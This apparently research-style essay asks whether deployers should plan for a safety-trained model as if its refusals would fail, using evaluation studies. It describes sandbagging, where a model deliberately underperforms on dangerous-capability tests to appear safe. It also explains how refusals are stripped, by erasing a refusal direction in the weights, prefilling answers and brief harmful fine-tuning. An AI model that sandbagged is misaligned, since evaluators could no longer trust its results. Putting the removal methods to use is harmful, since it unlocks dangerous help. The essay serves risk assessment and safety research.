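# Should deployers treat a safety-trained model as having its base model's risk profile?

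## What would it mean to treat a safety-trained model as its base model?

A large language model is a program that responds to text with text, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help with a biological weapon, but people keep finding ways round those refusals. Anyone who releases a model or builds a service on one has to decide how far to rely on them. One cautious answer is to plan as if the refusals were not there, and to treat the safety-trained model as having the same risks as its base model, the model before this training.

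The question became more pressing in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Much of the case for releasing such a model rests on its safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) had warned that safeguards might soon become "load bearing".

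### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples, mostly text, over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called the base model, has learned a great deal of knowledge, some of it dangerous, but developers have not yet trained it to act as an assistant.

Everything after that is post-training. Developers show the model examples of good answers and reward it for outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as a correct piece of mathematics. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline or avoid harmful behaviour. The rest mostly adds skill, and it adds a lot. Bengio and colleagues note that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.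 Much post-training is fine-tuning, which means further training on a comparatively small set of examples. Some providers let customers fine-tune models as a paid service, and anyone with the weights and the necessary hardware can do it themselves.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers may train a model for skill and refusal at the same time, rather than adding refusals to a finished model. A skilled version without refusals may therefore never have existed. A developer who wants to measure such a version, usually called a helpful-only model, has to make it on purpose.

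Other safeguards are outside the weights. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper checks customers' identities. One safety classifier (a separate AI system) screens each request, and another screens each reply. The developer bans users who persist and reports the worst of them to the authorities. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards) and retrains both the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours on the attacks it has found. It worries most about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

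These layers fail in different ways. Refusals trained into the weights are present in every copy of the model, but anyone with a copy can try to remove them by further training. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded copy can't alter a classifier on the provider's server, but the classifier can't stop them either, because their requests never pass through it.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

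Safety training is meant to change a model's propensities (what it tends to do). It may also reduce the model's abilities (what it can do, and how well). Whether it does is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement about worst-case planning depends on the answer.

In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that could produce the best allocation of staff to tasks but regularly doesn't because of a gender or age bias. In their statistical model, more ability always helps, but a tendency helps only within a certain range. For example, an agent that is too reckless or too timid will miss the best bet. They pushed six families of language models towards and away from four tendencies, and found that tendencies and abilities together predicted performance better than either did alone. The experiment supports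 the distinction between ability and tendency, but it provides little evidence about weapons because the tendencies were mild, such as a preference for red over blue.

Testing has to respect the same distinction. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early proposal from researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, called for separate tests of a model's dangerous abilities and its propensity to use them for harm. A related practice is to test the model without its safeguards (pre-mitigation evaluation) and again with them (post-mitigation evaluation). A clean record of refusals cannot replace the test without safeguards, because a model that refuses a hundred questions about pathogens may be able to answer all of them or none. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that tests of behaviour reveal outputs but not the mechanism behind them, and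 that two models with identical outputs may work quite differently inside.

A model's risk profile is the set of harms it could contribute to, with their likelihood and size. It depends on the model's abilities and propensities, and just as much on who can use the model and how. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that changing where and how a model runs can alter its risk profile considerably while its abilities stay the same. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, accordingly asks them to consider the software around a model as well as the model itself.

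How much a model's good tendencies reduce risk depends on the kind of harm. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on "scheming" by AI systems, grants that ability alone creates a risk, but puts it in a different order from the risk of a model with bad tendencies, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is fair when the worry is a model acting on its own. In deliberate misuse, however, the danger comes from the person giving the instructions, and compliance makes it worse. In accidents, such as a medical chatbot volunteering bad advice, nobody is attacking the safeguards, so the deployed model's tendencies are most of what there is to assess. The argument for assuming that refusals will fail therefore applies mainly to misuse.

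### Who the deployer is

The developer trains a model and the deployer puts it into use. How much a deployer can do about a failed refusal depends heavily on whether it also trained the model.

A laboratory that serves its own model has the most control. Because users can reach the model only through its service, the laboratory can monitor traffic, adjust classifiers, close accounts, retrain the model or switch it off. It also decides how much access to give, from a chat window to a fine-tuning service to the weights themselves. Most of this control depends on keeping the weights on its own servers. Bowen and colleagues list theft and insiders among the ways an attacker could bypass every deployed safeguard at once.

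A company that builds on someone else's hosted model, such as a retailer with a customer-service bot, controls much less. It writes the bot's standing instructions, chooses the data and tools the bot can reach, picks its own users, and can add filters and logs. It cannot inspect the weights, and it can alter them only if the provider sells fine-tuning. To learn what the model could do without refusals, it depends on what the provider chooses to tell it. The European Commission's text does recognise the importance of cooperation between developers and downstream businesses, including agreements to share information. But an attacker who wants the underlying model has no particular reason to go through a retailer. The retailer adds its own risk by giving the bot access to customer records and the power to issue refunds.

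An organisation that runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, has full control of its own copy but no control over others. A hospital can fine-tune the model, add classifiers and restrict access to staff. But no provider is there to ban abusers or fix vulnerabilities in its copy, and Tse and colleagues note that a developer's later fixes work only if downstream users adopt them. Strangers can also run the same weights without safeguards. The developer created that risk by publishing the weights and cannot take them back, and the hospital can do nothing to reduce it. Whether to plan for the worst case is therefore a different question for the hospital, which has to consider its own system, than for the developer, which has to consider everyone's.

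### Three versions of the claim

People who say that a safety-trained model should count as its base model may mean any of three things.

Under the literal version, deployers would plan for the base model as it stood after pretraining. This is simple, but it may understate the risk because it leaves out any skills that post-training added.

Under the no-refusals version, deployers should plan for the helpful-only model, meaning the fully capable model without its refusals. Clymer and colleagues assume this when they simulate a sudden collapse of safeguards, after which the assistant behaves just as it would have without them.

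The conditional version assumes the worst case only when people can remove the safeguards. Tse and colleagues, of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, state it most clearly. They would assess open-weight models by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, and hosted models as the provider runs them, with "system prompts, refusal training, and monitoring in place". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise prioritises worst-case misuse testing, including deliberate retraining, for open-weight models.

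The conditional version appeals as a compromise, but its condition is hard to define. Tse and colleagues concede that fine-tuning services can override the safeguards of hosted models, and jailbreaks require only an ordinary account. The difficulty and expense of removing safeguards vary from person to person. For open weights, the conditional version can also be stricter than the no-refusals version, because someone who fine-tunes a model can add specialist skill that the developer never gave it.

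### What the cautious assumption does to the sums

A rough formula makes the disagreement easier to locate. For deliberate misuse over some period,

**expected harm = attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × share of ability retained × added harm per success**

- *Attempts* are serious efforts to cause a given kind of harm with the model's help.
- *Chance of getting past the safeguards* is the fraction of those efforts that obtain the dangerous help.
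- *Share of ability retained* allows for damage done on the way in. A model may answer less well under a jailbreak than it normally would, and the share it loses is the jailbreak tax.
- *Added harm per success* is the average harm a breach would add if the model helped at full strength, over and above what the same people could have done with a search engine or another model.

The no-refusals version of the estimate sets both the chance of getting past the safeguards and the share of ability retained to one, which leaves attempts × added harm per success. If one attempt in five actually gets through and half the ability survives, this estimate is ten times too high. If nearly every attempt gets through and nearly all the ability survives, it is about right. If the added harm is close to zero, because the model without refusals provides no information that a library doesn't, the safeguards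 hardly affect the estimate. Bowen and colleagues accept that a model that refuses weakly may still be safe to deploy when it has no dangerous abilities to unlock.

The chance of getting past the safeguards depends on how persistent the attacker is. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* cited tests in which sophisticated attackers got through about half the time when given ten tries. If the tries were independent, the chance of success would be about 7% per try and about 97% after fifty. Real tries are not independent, and a provider that closes accounts may cut an attacker off long before the fiftieth. Still, safeguards that rarely fail on a single prompt could be almost certain to fail against someone who can keep trying for two weeks.

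Clymer and colleagues handle this by measuring safeguards in time. In their model the yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage per success, *f(t)* the distribution of how long people are willing to spend, and *p(t)* the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards stretch the time. Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and can use three a day. Without safeguards that takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards costs another 40, the same chance of success arrives only on day 60, by which time many people would have given up. Subtracting the risk that would exist with no assistant at all gives the assistant's own contribution. In these terms the cautious assumption sets the evasion time to zero. The authors call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and the same goes, more strongly, for the four-factor product. Harm need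 not shrink in proportion to ability: half a working method may be worth nothing.

Treating a safety-trained model as its base model can still underestimate the risk. As Tse and colleagues describe, one skilled team can strip the refusals from an open-weight model and post the result for anyone to download. All users then become much more likely to get past the safeguards, and they may also try more often once they hear that the modified model works. Clymer and colleagues assume that a published jailbreak leaves the number of attempts unchanged. An estimate that assumes the safeguards have no effect but uses the number of attempts from before the release could therefore be too low.

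### Three decisions

Deployers have at least three uses for such an estimate, and nothing guarantees that the same assumption suits them all.

Risk assessment estimates how much harm a model might do, usually before release. An assessor can report figures for the model both with and without safeguards, as Bowen and colleagues want. The worst case matters more when nobody can reverse the decision, such as releasing the model's weights.

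Access control means deciding who may use which version of a model, and through what channel. A single pessimistic figure omits information needed for this decision, because the chance of getting past the safeguards differs between channels. By Bowen and colleagues' reasoning, a dangerous model that refuses reliably might be acceptable behind a monitored service but not as a download, and a fine-tuning service for it would first need highly reliable safeguards.

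Incident response begins after a safeguard has failed. Someone with a working universal jailbreak has a close to certain chance of getting past the safeguards, so it is realistic to plan on that basis. Speed then matters most. Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer a month to react. They call this period arbitrary, and it would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. They also worry that overly conservative evaluations end up "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. A response plan runs less of that risk because most of its burden comes only after something has gone wrong.

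## Is the base model the right worst case?

Taken literally, planning for the base model means planning for a model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions, use a search engine or work on a task for hours. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, noted that base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical answers to questions that came without worked examples. Most attackers would rather have the post-trained model. The base model is the right worst case only if post-training adds nothing that matters for harm, and researchers have been debating a closely related question since April 2025.

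### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

The argument is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the part of post-training that rewards answers a computer can check. It is the method behind "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Scores go up a lot, but the model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more likely to produce solutions that were already within its reach.

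Researchers try to separate these with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If the model has a chance p of solving a particular problem on any one try, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, that problem hardly affects its single-attempt score, but the model has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. So pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all.

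Yue and colleagues compared models with and without reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images, using models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The models with reinforcement learning solved more problems on a single try, but the models without it overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of problems, the largest base model led by about 9% at 128 tries. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the working by hand. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved least often. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes existing ability easier to reach but loses some of it. The programming and image tests are weaker evidence about raw base models because they started from models that had already had some post-training.

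Even on this account, post-training can add ability through distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions. A small model trained this way performed much better than its base model, no matter how many tries each got.

Several groups have disputed the main result. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k counts right answers reached by bad reasoning. They had another model check the working and counted a success only when both the working and the answer were correct. By that standard, a 32-billion-weight model trained with reinforcement learning beat its base model at every number of tries up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues' hand checks suggest that lucky guesses are rarer than this result implies, but they covered only a few dozen problems. Wen's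 result depends on an automated judge, which the team only partly checked by hand.

The decline at many tries may also be a side effect of how people run the training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a standard recipe tries each problem eight times. If one try in eight succeeds, the estimated pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is indistinguishable from 1. More training on that problem can't raise the figure, but it keeps narrowing the range of solutions the model produces. In the paper's run, fifteen extra passes through the training problems raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training only on problems with no successes so far raised pass@256 on hard benchmarks above the base model's. Ordinary training also let the model solve some problems that the base model had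 failed 256 times, though the model no longer solved a larger number that the base model had. But 256 failures don't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem, which is a weakness of every experiment of this kind.

Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacks seems to depend a good deal on the kind of problem. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained their own models from scratch, so they knew that pretraining had covered only arithmetic puzzles of two to ten steps. Reinforcement learning did not raise pass@128 on puzzles of that length. Reinforcement learning on puzzles of 11 to 14 steps, just beyond what pretraining had covered, raised pass@128 on harder puzzles by up to 42%. The models were tiny and the setting artificial, but a survey of the wider literature, *Reward Modeling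 for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes much the same pattern, with new behaviour appearing mainly near the edge of what the base model can already do.

Tool use is closer to real misuse than school arithmetic is, but the evidence on it is thin. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions by searching a small collection of documents. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the first, the trained agent solved 81 at least once in 64 tries, against 77 before training. It gained five questions and lost one, a difference that could easily be luck, and it did slightly worse on a single try. The starting model had also already learned to follow instructions, so the study didn't test a base model.

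An October 2026 experiment is the best evidence that much of the ability is already in the base model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to 120 problems from a hard American mathematics competition. They overrode it only where the reinforcement-trained version would have preferred a different next word or word fragment, about 4% of the time. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, against 19.3% for the trained model. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised accuracy to 13.2%. But the replacement words came from the trained model, and the base model did not find them unaided. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) had reported that a better way of sampling answers from a base model could match reinforcement learning without any training. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, it helped on easier problems but brought no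 consistent gain on the competition ones.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) is the latest sceptical paper, but it adds little to that case. It covers one small model on grade-school arithmetic, and that model's pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% during training.

The dispute has limited importance for planning, because pass@256 counts a success if any of 256 answers is right, and in practice somebody has to recognise the right one. Researchers testing mathematics have an answer key, but a novice with 256 laboratory protocols, only one of them sound, would find it much harder to identify that one. Checking is easier in hacking, where an attacker can try each exploit on a test machine, so a base model's wider range of attempts might be useful there.

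Gains in reliability also compound over the steps of a task. In the competition-maths study, reinforcement learning raised the same base model's score from 71% to 84% on an easier set of problems. If a task had ten independent steps of that difficulty, the chance of completing all ten would rise from about 3% to about 18%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates abilities the base model lacked by making simple steps reliable enough to chain together. Whether or not this counts as a new ability, it helps someone finish the task, so the raw base model is a poor worst case. Most of this research also uses models of 32 billion weights or fewer, because the experiments are expensive, so it may miss what the leading laboratories' much larger training runs add.

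### Base models that refuse

The literal version also assumes that a model never refuses requests before safety training, but some base models do.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful instructions to three small base models. On average, the base models refused 48% of them and their chat versions refused 90%. Both versions refused about 3% of harmless requests. In two of the three families, the same internal pattern controlled refusal before and after chat training, so the training seems to have strengthened a pattern that already existed.

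Contamination may explain only some of the refusals. Pretraining data collected in recent years contains chatbot transcripts, refusals included. Commenters on the article also noted that the developers of one model had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and that a successor to another had learned partly from synthetic text and examples of instructions, so they doubted whether such models still counted as base models. But the third model, LLaMA 1, learned almost entirely from text that predates ChatGPT, and it also refused about half the time, though its refusals were blunter and some amounted to saying it did not understand. Pythia, an older model with a well-documented training set, refused 13% of the time. One commenter suggested that assistants in ordinary writing quite often turn down harmful instructions, so a model trained to predict text will predict refusals.

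The exact rates don't deserve much weight, because the researchers counted refusals by looking for stock opening phrases, and small changes to the prompt moved the results a lot. Pythia's refusal rate rose from 13% to 100% once the prompt described a polite and helpful assistant. But the finding does make testing the base model a less reliable way to measure what it can do. Poor answers to dangerous questions could be due to ignorance, refusal or confusion about what the tester wanted. The finding also makes it less clear what counts as "before safety training". A developer that filters its pretraining text, or mixes in transcripts of a well-behaved assistant, has already begun to shape what the model will refuse to do.

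### The helpful-only model

A developer can make a helpful-only model by repeating the post-training without the examples that teach refusal, or by training the finished model to stop refusing. OpenAI used the second method with gpt-oss, its open-weight model of 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a short extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its scores on tests of general ability.

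Helpful-only models are the usual stand-in for the worst case partly because they are convenient. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that a developer can make one and use it to test many different abilities. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, and for many purposes it is enough to prompt a helpful-only model and give it suitable tools.

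But a helpful-only model may never have been trained on the dangerous task, and an attacker with the weights could train it on that task first. In the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*, one reader argued that testers must therefore fine-tune the model towards the attacker's goal. Another replied that fine-tuning isn't needed to get past refusals but is useful for bringing out stronger abilities. The second reader is right that these are separate jobs, and a tester who only gets past refusals will miss any abilities that fine-tuning would have brought out.

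| Version | Refusals | Skill from post-training | Extra practice on the dangerous task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Some | No | No |
| Released model | Many | Yes | No |
| Helpful-only model | Few or none | Yes | No |
| Fully elicited model | Few or none | Yes | Yes |

*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues for testing the fully elicited model. Developers would train versions for a dangerous ability, such as designing a new biological weapon, to find out how capable someone could make the model. Only OpenAI had committed to this, and the author found limited evidence that it had followed through. One commenter, who had helped start this kind of testing in 2022, recalled warning colleagues that the testing would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it.

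Another commenter noted that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist on the day of release, because outsiders keep building better tools around it. No developer can fully solve this problem. Someone replied that this is generally true, but that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in house and don't seem to test those either.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The later gpt-oss study shows what such a test involves. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They used the training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They left out a third danger on OpenAI's list, AI that improves itself, because they thought the model was far from the relevant threshold and that a little more training wouldn't close the gap. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning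 expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have built a comparable model from scratch.

For biology, they removed the model's refusals and gave it further reinforcement learning on biological questions, with access to a web browser. Some of this training focused on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where the model was furthest behind human experts. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges like those in security competitions, with access to a command line and a browser.

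OpenAI first compared gpt-oss with o3, an earlier closed model, because it had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold for biology. A model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology comparison used a helpful-only version of o3, while the hacking comparison used the ordinary version because it refused only 0.7% of the time. For biology, OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

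In biology, the released model scored roughly zero on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After the fine-tuning, it beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. It still did worse than the experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical know-how and lower on the other three in-house tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, helped run four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned versions scored about the same as o3 on these and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

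Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but often not by much. It matched Kimi K2 on practical know-how and was slightly ahead of DeepSeek on one test of laboratory procedures. On the long-form questions, its differences from all three competing models were within the noise. It had a clear lead only on a new troubleshooting test that OpenAI had built for the purpose. OpenAI had also cut several sets of biology-related pretraining text roughly in half. That seems to have made little difference, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction.

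The special training barely improved the model's hacking. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model failed completely unless it got hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the fine-tuned model didn't try the browser 74% of the time. Most of its failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. The team also tried training the model to imitate successful solutions and several ways of picking the best of many attempts, but none of these added more than four percentage points. The team estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many tries might be acceptable to someone privately searching open-source code for flaws, but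 would probably deter someone who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights, though Wallace and colleagues say the final judgement of risk also depended on other factors, such as the available safeguards. They argued that even the model deliberately made more dangerous was, on the whole, no more capable than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the threshold. They also argued that people could already get an open-weight model that was nearly as good for biology.

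The relative argument is probably sound for that release, but risky to use repeatedly. The team did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools, which would tend to exaggerate gpt-oss's lead. But if each developer compares its model only with the last one released, a series of small steps can take models past the threshold, as the paper warns. The absolute argument depends more heavily on how hard the testers tried. They admit to using small training sets and simple tools, and they didn't put back the dangerous text that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. OpenAI also had an interest in the result because it was testing its own model.

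For gpt-oss, assuming that refusals would fail changed the results in biology but not in hacking. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser, which suggests that a helpful-only version with good tools would have performed fairly close to the fully elicited one. This may not hold for other models, since gpt-oss had already had extensive reinforcement learning before anyone tried to make it more dangerous.

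### When a test sets a ceiling

A worst-case test is supposed to produce a score that no real attacker will beat. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, when the danger is a human attacker, this depends mainly on whether the testers are better at the job than the people they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try. Two employees with a week to write prompts would give much weaker assurance, and even the contractors might not be as capable as a government weapons programme. The tests also measure substitutes for dangerous tasks. Most of OpenAI's biology questions were harmless in themselves, so somebody still had to judge what a score on laboratory troubleshooting implies about weapons.

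A ceiling can also go out of date. People find better ways to fine-tune models and better tools to put around them, so an old model becomes more capable without any change to the weights its developer released. OpenAI's figures for gpt-oss, for example, are a ceiling only for the methods of 2025. Redwood proposes dividing a deployment into short periods and repeating the test in each. That works while the weights stay on the developer's servers, because the developer can respond to a bad result. After an open release, the testers would have to match everything the research community might invent later, and Redwood doubts that any developer can do that. The developer has to forecast those improvements instead and leave a margin for error.

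The model itself may also perform below its ability, even without any strategy. A model that has learned to imitate people may reproduce what a person would say about a task instead of finding the best way to do it, and some reluctance to cause harm may survive helpful-only training. Redwood expects such training to remove a general reluctance, because the reluctance will show up on many training examples. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to appear safe, is a harder case. If the model did so only on the few tests that matter most, helpful-only training might never affect the behaviour.

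Fine-tuning on the dangerous task should help here, provided that the model also holds back during the fine-tuning and that the training penalises it for doing so, but either condition can fail. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one task, and that task is in the test half, the sandbagging will go undetected. Human demonstrations may also teach a worse method than the model's own best one. On one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did, so training them to copy people could lower their results. Reinforcement learning avoids that problem but can reward only what the model tries, and a model could avoid the strategies that work.

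In early 2025, Redwood's author thought models were not yet capable of such targeted sandbagging and that prompting a helpful-only model would therefore be enough. That opinion is about models several generations old, so a developer relying on it today would need to check whether it still holds. Redwood suggests looking for scores that fall unexpectedly below the trend set by earlier models, or a model that fails easy questions while passing hard ones.

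In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues tested elicitation directly. They trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough. This is encouraging, especially for testers who can fine-tune. But the researchers had trained these models to underperform, and a model that came to do so by itself might hide its ability in a way that is harder to undo. The experiment also requires researchers to know the model's full score in advance, so that they can tell when they have recovered it, and they have no such score for an ability that nobody has yet elicited.

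## Does safety training remove dangerous abilities, and what does fine-tuning bring back?

Nearly all the evidence suggests that ordinary safety training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in place. If training erased the knowledge, anyone who got past the refusals would find little. Password-locked models prove that training can hide an ability without destroying it, but researchers trained them for that purpose. The evidence on ordinary safety training comes from studies of how refusal works inside a model and from tests of what happens when somebody removes it.

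### How refusal works inside a model

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied toy models whose abilities they knew exactly. They took a model that could count how often one letter appeared in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could answer correctly by counting the old letter and adding a constant. Fine-tuned models typically kept the original ability and learned a small adjustment to it, which the team called a "wrapper". Deleting a few weights or neurons, or training for a few more steps, brought the old behaviour back. The team found similar results in small language models trained on simple stories.

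None of these models had safety training, so the paper raised a hypothesis about refusals but didn't test it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews several later studies of real alignment methods. One found that training on people's preferences left a model's ability to write toxic text in place and taught the model to bypass it. Another found that safety fine-tuning made a minimal change to the weights that diverted unsafe requests away from the usual processing.

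As a model processes a request, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and each list can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction in that space that separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and found one that controlled refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights. The models largely stopped refusing a standard set of 100 harmful requests when the direction was erased. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

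The edit requires access to the weights and cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights. The edited models did about as well as the originals on most tests of ability. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 79.9% before the edit, and 90.8% on school mathematics, compared with 91.2%. Only scores on a test of truthfulness fell consistently, by 1 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. That test includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to what models learn to refuse.

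The edit worked better on some models than others. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, it succeeded about 80% of the time on three Qwen models. On Llama-2 70B, it succeeded 4.4% of the time with the model's default safety instructions and 62.9% without them. Someone who has the weights can omit those instructions, so the higher figure is the relevant one for a worst case.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, asked where in an answer safety training has its effect. A model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, choosing from a list of probabilities. At each position in a harmful answer, the team compared the safety-trained model's probabilities with the base model's:

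D = Σ p_safe(w) × log( p_safe(w) / p_base(w) )

where the sum runs over every possible next token *w*. D is zero if safety training changed nothing at that position. They calculated it for answers to 330 harmful requests and found that it was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. The training had mostly changed how answers begin.

This fits how the models behave. The chat version of Llama-2 7B began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its reply with the first words of a refusal. Conversely, when an answer already began harmfully, the chance that a safety-trained model would continue rose from near zero to over 50%. Qi's team attributed this to the training examples. People rarely write examples in which an assistant starts to help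 with a crime and then stops, and a model that always refuses immediately gets no practice at stopping later.

If refusal depends mostly on the first few words of a response, a little fine-tuning should be enough to remove it. Qi's team fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on 100 harmful examples. The model gave harmful answers 1.5% of the time before fine-tuning, 22.4% after two weight updates and 87.9% after six.

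### What later research changed

All three accounts come from models that are now at least two years old, and researchers have since revised the accounts. *Minionese (2026)*, a study of safety across languages, summarises two of the main corrections. One group found that families of directions can control refusal, not just one direction. Another found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it.

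*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models. Some were refusals of requests involving crime or hate speech, and others were responses to questions that lacked necessary information or asked for something the model couldn't do. The directions for these differed a lot, and a few were almost at right angles. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more of everything, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. When the team erased the direction for safety refusals, those refusals collapsed, while the models still turned down roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests. Refusal is therefore more complicated than Arditi's team suggested, but erasing one direction still disabled the refusals that matter for misuse.

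The "few tokens" account has held up better as a description of what models write than of what happens inside them. In *Any-Depth Alignment (2025)*, researchers interrupted a harmful answer with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The activations at that marker separated harmful text from harmless text, and did so more clearly further into the answer. *ShallowDefend (2026)* still treats the shallowness of safety training in current models as known, but relies on the 2024 result for this.

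Removing refusals by editing a model's weights, known as "abliteration", might also work less well on newer models. The developer of one editing method has said that older methods increasingly fail on the latest models. Young tested this in November 2026 on five pairs of older and newer models, including Qwen2.5-32B with Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-2-27B with Gemma-4-31B, by measuring the share of 972 harmful requests that each model still refused after the edit. With the older methods, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than its predecessor's. With the newer method, it ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher.

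Some newer models were clearly harder to edit, but there was no general trend. Even within a pair, the results depended on the test. Gemma's apparent improvement under the older methods came entirely from requests for malicious code and reversed on the public test sets. Every method had the same limited budget, and Young ran the newer method only once per model, while a patient attacker could keep trying.

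### Open weights: the Safety Gap study

Arditi's team showed that general ability survives the removal of refusals, but a school mathematics test is a poor measure of whether a model can help with a weapon. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested something closer to that in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025). They studied two families of open-weight models, Llama-3 (1 to 405 billion weights) and Qwen-2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion).

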